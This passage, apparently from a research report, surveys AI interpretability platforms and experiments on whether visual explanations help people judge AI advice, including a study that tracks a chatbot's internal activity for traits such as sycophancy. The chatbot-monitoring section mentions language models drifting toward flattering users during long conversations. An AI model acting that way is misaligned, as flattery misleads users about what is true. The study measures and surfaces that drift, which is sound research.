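| Date | Addition |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Public source code and 4 terabytes of data |
| June 2025 | Attribution graphs on demand |
| November 2025 | Features from Llama 3.3 70B |
| April 2026 | Graphs that include attention |
| June 2026 | HeadVis, with more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models |
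| July 2026 | The Jacobian lens |
| November 2026 | 8.6 million neurons from 9 models, and 1.3 million explanations from the community |

As platforms add material, it does not necessarily become more reliable. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced a viewer for an experimental OpenAI model with a warning that the work had not been fully validated. Neuronpedia also reported that a tool for translating a model's internal activity into sentences worked surprisingly well for simple concepts in a small model, but it could not reproduce more complex findings, such as how a model plans a poem.

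The service needs public weights, so users cannot use it to trace the leading commercial models. They can browse graphs that Anthropic made of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but cannot make new ones. The service has also limited the length of prompts, which in August 2025 could have at most 64 tokens per graph, too few for most loan applications.

### How the platforms compare

| Platform | Models | What it shows | Main users | Example of a result | Type of evidence |
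|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| explAIner | Neural networks in TensorFlow | Influential inputs and parts of the network | Developers, model users, students | A misread 7 corrected | Demonstration; opinions of nine people |
| What-If Tool | Models that classify or predict numbers | How outputs change with inputs | Developers and analysts | A missing input restored in a working system | Three case studies |
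| Learning Interpretability Tool | Text models at first, later also images and tables | Influential words, errors by group, altered inputs | Developers and researchers | Gender bias measured in pronoun systems | Case studies by its builders |
| InterpretML | Its own readable models, and others through SHAP or LIME | The points for each input | Data scientists | A dangerous asthma pattern, in an earlier version | Medical case study; interviews and a survey |
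| Responsible AI dashboard | Mainly models for tables | Groups with many errors, counterfactuals | Data scientists | Errors located in example models | Demonstrations |
| Neuronpedia | Language models with public weights | Internal features and their effects on one another | Interpretability researchers | Early features general, later ones specialised | Steering tests; research by users |

Neuronpedia was still adding material in November 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the other five platforms still receive regular updates, so a team should check a platform's latest release before relying on it. This matters especially for explAIner, which has to remain compatible with TensorBoard.

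The platforms' clearest achievement is making methods available. A researcher who wants an attribution graph of a small language model no longer needs to train a transcoder, and an analyst can draw a partial dependence plot without writing code.

Existing platforms have also helped experts find faults, though the evidence consists of individual cases. With both the swapped measurements and the asthma pattern, the model performed well by the usual metrics, but someone who knew the subject saw that the picture made no sense. A display cannot replace that knowledge, because someone with no expectations about the missing input would have seen a flat line and not investigated it.

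There is much less evidence that platforms inform non-experts. The MIT students and explAIner's novices had technical training. Microsoft offers a document summarising the Responsible AI dashboard's results for people without technical training, which could help a manager or an auditor. But none of the six platforms is mainly for someone like the refused applicant, who has no access to the lender's model and wants an answer about one decision.

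Among these cases, only the missing input clearly led to a change in a deployed system, and *The What-If Tool* does not report how much the predictions improved. Companies may have made other corrections without publishing them, since few would want to publicise their bugs. We therefore cannot tell from the published cases how often platforms lead to changes.

### Whom the field serves and what it tests

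Research on visualisation more widely has the same imbalance. In July 2025, Chatzimparmpas summarised a review of 542 techniques for increasing trust in AI. Of these, 424 were for practitioners or domain experts, 204 for AI experts, 113 for developers and 104 for beginners, with some techniques counted more than once because they had several audiences. There was no separate category for people affected by a decision.

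It makes sense to design many of these tools for experts, who are in the best position to correct a model. But results from experts are weak evidence about whether an applicant, a patient or a defendant would understand the same display.

Of the 542 techniques, 196 (36%) had no evaluation. This share was 15 percentage points lower than in the review's 2020 edition, so testing has become more common. However, the review classes the evaluations of only 27 techniques, about 5% of the total, as comparative. Without a comparison, a study can show that people managed to use a display, but not that they did better than they would have with a table, a sentence or an older tool.

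### From one success to a general claim

In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) closely read 52 papers on interactive displays for people who build or improve models, to examine whether the evidence supports researchers' claims about these tools. The sample included papers on the What-If Tool, BaobabView, iForest, RuleMatrix and Summit. They chose only papers that explained how the display could lead to a change in a model or its development, then looked for evidence that it had.

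| What the paper contained | Papers, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A case study of someone using the display, real or imagined | 52 |
| An action that could follow from what the user saw | 42 |
| An action that someone actually took | 27 |
| An action taken by an expert, not just by the paper's own researchers | 15 |
| A description or measurement of the action's effect | 19 |
| A measurement of how well users performed | 8 |

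More than 60% of the papers gave no concrete evidence that the display had improved the model, although this was usually the aim of building it. These displays may still have helped, since an expert may have improved the model after the study ended or learned something useful that led to no immediate change.

Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful case study to an existence proof, which in mathematics shows that at least one example of something exists. If an analyst uses a new display to find a fault in a model, the case shows that the display can be useful. To show that it is useful on average, researchers would have to study more cases and compare them with what experts do without the display. Readers also need to know how hard it was to find the successful case. A display that reveals a fault in the first model someone examines is more promising than one that does so only in the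 twentieth, but most papers omit the number of attempts made before the published example.

The choice of data can make success more likely. Many papers used standard, well-studied image collections, and some counted a display as successful when it showed a known pattern. This is a sensible first check, since a display that missed a known pattern would be of little use. But the builders may adjust the design until the known pattern is easy to see, and the display may then work less well for unexpected patterns.

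The choice of participants raises a similar problem. In several papers, the experts who evaluated a display had also helped design it, so they already knew how it worked and it reflected their own requests. In three papers, the researchers themselves acted as the experts during design. Only five papers involved both machine learning experts and specialists in the subject of the data, although many of the displays required both kinds of knowledge. A credit specialist might not understand a chart of a network's errors, and a machine learning expert might not notice an implausible debt figure.

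Subramonyam and Hullman want researchers to report how long users took to learn a system, what confused them, how the model performed before and after any change, and how much searching it took to find the published examples. These details would be easy to include and would help a company judge whether it could expect similar results. Their review covers only a selection of papers up to 2022, 20 of them about convolutional networks, so it cannot show whether newer tools for language models and agents have better evidence behind them.

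### The case for small expert studies

People who build specialised tools have good reasons to test them with only a few experts, since suitable people are busy and may be scarce. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues chose three specialists to test XALIGN, their display of conflicting explanations, because a large group of easily available people would have lacked the necessary background. They describe the results as initial feedback.

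Two tools for other kinds of data analysis further illustrate the argument. *TBSSvis* (2020) describes software for separating mixed signals that change over time. Its builders interviewed five outside experts in two sessions, lasting two and a half hours and one hour. The builders said that they had no comparable tool to test theirs against numerically, and that interviews would give them much deeper insights. *You can't always sketch what you want* (2017) describes a system that lets scientists search for patterns in charts. Of the nine people who evaluated it, six had helped develop it and three had never seen it before. Including newcomers is an easy way to find out whether a system makes sense to people who didn't design it.

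Small studies are good at finding problems with a design. If a confusing button would trouble one expert in three, there is an 87% chance it will trouble at least one in a group of five. Small studies are much worse at showing how well a tool works. Even if all five experts complete a task, the success rate among experts in general could, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as low as 55%.

Subramonyam and Hullman accept small studies as a way to explore new designs, but object to papers that use them to claim that a type of display improves models in general. A study of five experts can justify building the next version of a tool, but a lender deciding whether to depend on the tool needs different evidence.

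Kathirgamanathan and colleagues suggest following experts over a longer period as the next step. Where few people have the relevant expertise, this may be more realistic than recruiting hundreds of participants. A lender could ask a few analysts to use a display in their normal work for a year and record every fault they investigate, including false alarms, and every correction they make. If the lender randomly assigned some models to be checked with the display and others with the analysts' usual methods, it could also see whether the display helped them find faults they would otherwise have missed.

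## Do visual explanations help people rely on AI only when they should?

Most of the platforms help developers find faults in a model. But a loan officer who receives a recommendation to refuse an application can't repair the model and only has to decide whether the recommendation is right. Researchers have run experiments with thousands of people to see whether explanations improve such decisions.

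### Measuring reliance

The most informative experiments have four steps:

1. The participant answers a question alone.
2. The software shows the AI's answer, with or without an explanation.
3. The participant gives a final answer.
4. The researchers count how often people accepted the AI's right answers and, separately, its wrong ones.

The first answer matters because someone who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer without it. Some experiments skip this step and compare groups that see different displays. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

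*weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|*

where *u₁* is the person's first answer, *u₂* is the final answer and *m* is the model's answer. If someone values an apartment at $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000, the weight of advice is 0.75. This shows how far the person moved, but not whether moving was wise.

An explanation can make people agree with the AI more often without improving their decisions, so it matters to count the AI's right and wrong answers separately. Suppose a loan officer agrees or disagrees with 100 recommendations, 80 of which are right.

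| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Total accepted | Officer's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76 | 80 |
| With an explanation | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92 | 80 |

The explanation leads the officer to accept eight more right recommendations and eight more wrong ones, so the officer's overall accuracy stays the same. The officer also does no better than the AI would alone. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either would separately.

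If there are more than two possible answers, people can reject a wrong one and still not find the right one. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* gives a hypothetical example of two people who can always tell whether an AI is right, although it is right only 10% of the time. One of them would solve 80% of the problems alone and the other 50%. With the AI they would solve 82% and 55%, so people who judge the AI equally well can still get very different results.

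Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the AI turns out to be right. Suppose a loan officer uses an AI that predicts two borrowers with identical applications will repay, and one defaults. The officer should have accepted one prediction and rejected the other by the usual definition, although nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate if people follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. Their definition is fairer to the officer but harder to apply, because researchers have to decide what the officer could have known.

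### Transparent models and apartment prices

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the whole calculation, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. Every group saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's estimates came from the display.

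In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact calculation were best at guessing what the model would predict. But for ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. People who could see the calculation stayed closer to this price than people who could not. A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

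The likely reason is that the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the calculation essentially disappeared. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the calculation corrected the model's errors better than people shown it in the earlier experiments. Asking people for their own estimate first may therefore change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

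### Explanations compared with confidence scores

An explanation should be more useful than something simpler, such as a percentage showing how confident the AI is. Many early studies could not show this because the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have looked helpful. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%.

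In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either a heatmap of the review's most influential words or, for the logic questions, a short written argument.

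For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words, 88%. In all three tasks, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't measurably improve accuracy further.

For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference that the overall averages don't show. On book reviews, however, people who saw the highlights did about 5% better than the confidence-only group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were mostly easy to spot, which may have taught people to be careful.

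Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either, although people liked them. In the beer task, 70% of people who saw one version of these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

### Making people think first

People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, rather than examine the explanation closely. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient had the most carbohydrates and what should replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

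Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Made to answer, wait or ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

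The delays reduced the share of people who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. A gain of 19 percentage points on a quarter of the questions should have raised the overall result by almost 5 points. The overall result rose by only 1, so people probably rejected more of the AI's right answers too.

Every group that used the AI also saw explanations, so the experiment can't show how much of the over-reliance the explanations caused. As in the study of argument maps, people's opinions of a display were a poor guide to its effects. Those who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited significantly from the delays.

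### Charts that data scientists misread

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how critically data scientists read charts of models. They planted problems in census data and watched 11 data scientists examine a model with either SHAP or InterpretML. For example, they changed the age to 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes, as can happen when software fills in missing values with the average. The charts then showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age.

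Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, about half of whom saw charts with the names of the inputs rearranged so that the least important seemed to matter most. This group was less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts did affect their judgement. But they were just as confident in the explanations and just as willing to put the model into use. About two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready for use.

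Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. InterpretML's charts were easier to read than SHAP's. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model.

Everyone in the survey saw charts, so Kaur and colleagues could not test whether the charts made people more likely to approve the model. Approving a model is also a different decision from accepting one of its answers, though people can get either decision wrong if they assume that a clear chart means the model is sound.

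### What newer research adds

These experiments used AI that is now outdated: a price formula, models for tables of data, a text model from 2019 and a simulated assistant. People may still respond to explanations in similar ways, but the consequences depend on how often the AI is right.

Suppose the loan officer's AI were right about 95 recommendations in 100, and the explanation again raised acceptance from 85% to 95% for right recommendations and from 40% to 80% for wrong ones. The officer's correct decisions would rise from about 84 to about 91, even though the officer would accept four of the five wrong recommendations. An explanation that merely persuades people can therefore improve results when the AI is very accurate.

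People often reject good advice from AI. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a 2025 systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues found that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, with large differences between settings. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

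Recent papers offer little evidence that explanations generally help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, published in November 2026, cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations had no additional effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* reports that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at judging them. But it also cites a result in which explanations helped people decide when to hand a task to the AI by showing where its reasoning differed from their own.

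### A live chart of a chatbot's internal activity

A chatbot's behaviour can change gradually during a long conversation, for instance by becoming more flattering, without any single reply looking wrong. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether a chart of the model's internal activity helps people follow such changes. The three MIT Media Lab researchers first released the experiment in May 2026 as *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*.

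They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model with public weights, and measured six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), romantic behaviour, sophistication and sounding robotic. The measurement works as follows:

1. The model answers 40 questions under instructions to show a trait, and again under instructions to show its opposite.
2. The researchers average the model's internal activity over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. The difference, *v*, is a direction that stands for the trait.
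3. During a conversation, they take the activity *a* at the end of the user's message, just before the model replies, and calculate how far it points in that direction: *s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²*.
4. They rescale the scores so that the most extreme values from simulated conversations become 1 and −1.

For example, if *v* is (1, 2) and *a* is (3, 1), then *a · v* and *‖v‖²* are both 5, and the score before rescaling is 1.

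To check the scores, the researchers wrote instructions asking for each trait at ten levels, and the scores rose almost linearly with the level requested. In simulated conversations, however, some traits' scores changed much more than others. With an ordinary assistant, messages meant to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, but those meant to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages failed to make the model flatter the user or the score barely detects flattery.

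The chart is a ring beside the conversation. Its inner part groups desirable traits in green, potentially harmful ones in red and neutral ones in grey, and stronger traits have longer wedges. A panel below plots one trait from message to message. After each message, the software highlights the trait that changed most and adds a label to the conversation, such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic". Clicking an earlier point in the panel returns the user to the message that caused the change.

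The experiment's 246 participants each held two ten-minute conversations. Nobody saw a chart in the first. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to see only a list of the traits, 85 to see a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions and 80 to see the live chart. Each person talked once to an ordinary assistant and once to a bold character willing to role-play.

Before and after each conversation, people rated the six traits. The researchers put the ratings on the same scale as the scores and calculated the typical gap:

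*error = √[ (1/6) Σ (ratingₜ − scoreₜ)² ]*

where *t* stands for each trait in turn. The main comparison used ratings from after the conversation and the model's average scores during it. A smaller error means better calibration, in the sense that people's ratings agree more closely with the scores.

Without a chart, errors in the first conversation were about 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, and people were slightly less accurate after talking to the model than before. In the second conversation, people with either chart had errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than people without one. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the live chart than with the fixed one. These effects were modest, and the charts helped mainly with the role-playing character. The live chart was not significantly better than the fixed one when the researchers compared ratings with the model's scores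 at the end of the conversation.

Among people without a chart, trust in the model rose by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, and ratings of their own ability to predict its behaviour rose by 0.41 points. People with charts showed no significant increase in either. Karny and colleagues suggest that the charts kept people from becoming overconfident. That is plausible, but a significant rise in only one group does not establish that the groups differed.

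The main weakness is that the researchers judged people's ratings against the same scores the chart displays, so someone could do well by reading the chart and remembering roughly where the wedges had been. Karny and colleagues reply that people had to combine information from the whole conversation. That is true of the live chart, but the results still show only that people learned what the chart displayed.

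One participant ignored the live chart, read the replies and gave the chatbot the highest rating for empathy. The researchers counted this as a large error because the empathy score had been negative throughout, although they acknowledge that the replies seemed supportive. The participant may have missed something hidden in the model, or the score may have been wrong. Independent judges could help settle this by rating the conversations without seeing the scores. The experiment did not ask anyone to accept or reject advice, so it did not test whether the chart would help people rely on the chatbot only when they should.

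### Do pictures persuade by looking scientific?

One worry is that a chart of a model's internal activity may impress people simply because it looks scientific. In 2008 the psychologists David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that readers rated the reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when the articles included a brain image. Five years later, Robert Michael and colleagues published ten attempts to repeat the result, with nearly 2,000 people in total, and found that the image had little or no effect.

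Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that adding a simple chart to a description of a drug made more people believe the drug worked, even though the chart only repeated the text. In four replications with 623 people, published in 2018, Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen found that text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. The chart did seem to help people understand the information slightly better.

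A scientific appearance alone therefore seems unlikely to persuade most people. Kaur and colleagues' rearranged charts, which lowered confidence in the model, also support this. Some of the data scientists said they trusted the tools because the tools were popular or the displays looked transparent, but these remarks do not show that a chart would have persuaded them regardless of its content.

Pictures can still mislead through their content. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text, and a wrong picture paired with a wrong written explanation could mislead people further. When the picture and the text disagreed, people were more likely to question the AI. Designers should therefore be more concerned about a heatmap marking the wrong place than about it looking too much like a brain scan.

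### When an explanation makes the answer easier to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to verify. In their main example, an AI judges whether a maze has a way out. If it gives only the answer, people have to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the path, they can check whether the line crosses a wall. A path that does shows that the AI has not found a way out, though one may still exist.

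Whether people can verify an AI's answer depends on both the picture and the question. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the path to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, because the viewer would still have to find the paths to the other two. Drawing the shortest path to each exit would make the answer easy to check.

Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In five cases, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance. The other 24 either showed no complementary performance or gave no sign that the explanation had caused it. The pattern is striking, but they classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published.

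The experiments with apartment prices and reviews fit the argument fairly well. People cannot tell whether a total is right from knowing that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, and highlighted words cannot replace reading the whole review. The results for bird photographs in HIVE also fit, since people who could not identify the species accepted almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The study of argument maps fits as well, because the maps helped with hard verbal puzzles, where readers could check each box against the clues, but not with visual puzzles.

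Buçinca and colleagues' results fit a simple version of the argument less well. Their explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI's errors came from missing the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, which was visible in the photograph. People could have caught these errors by comparing the list with the photograph, but most of those who were shown the explanation straight away did not. An explanation that makes checking possible is not enough if people have no reason to check. Fok and Weld allow for this, noting that motivation and effort also matter.

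In many important decisions, there is little people can verify. Even with a perfectly faithful waterfall chart, a loan officer can't check whether an applicant will repay, because repayment depends partly on future events. But the officer can check some of the facts behind the prediction, such as whether the applicant still owes a particular debt.

Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about individual cases. They accept that a faithful explanation can help someone debug or audit a model even if it does not help anyone verify a particular answer.
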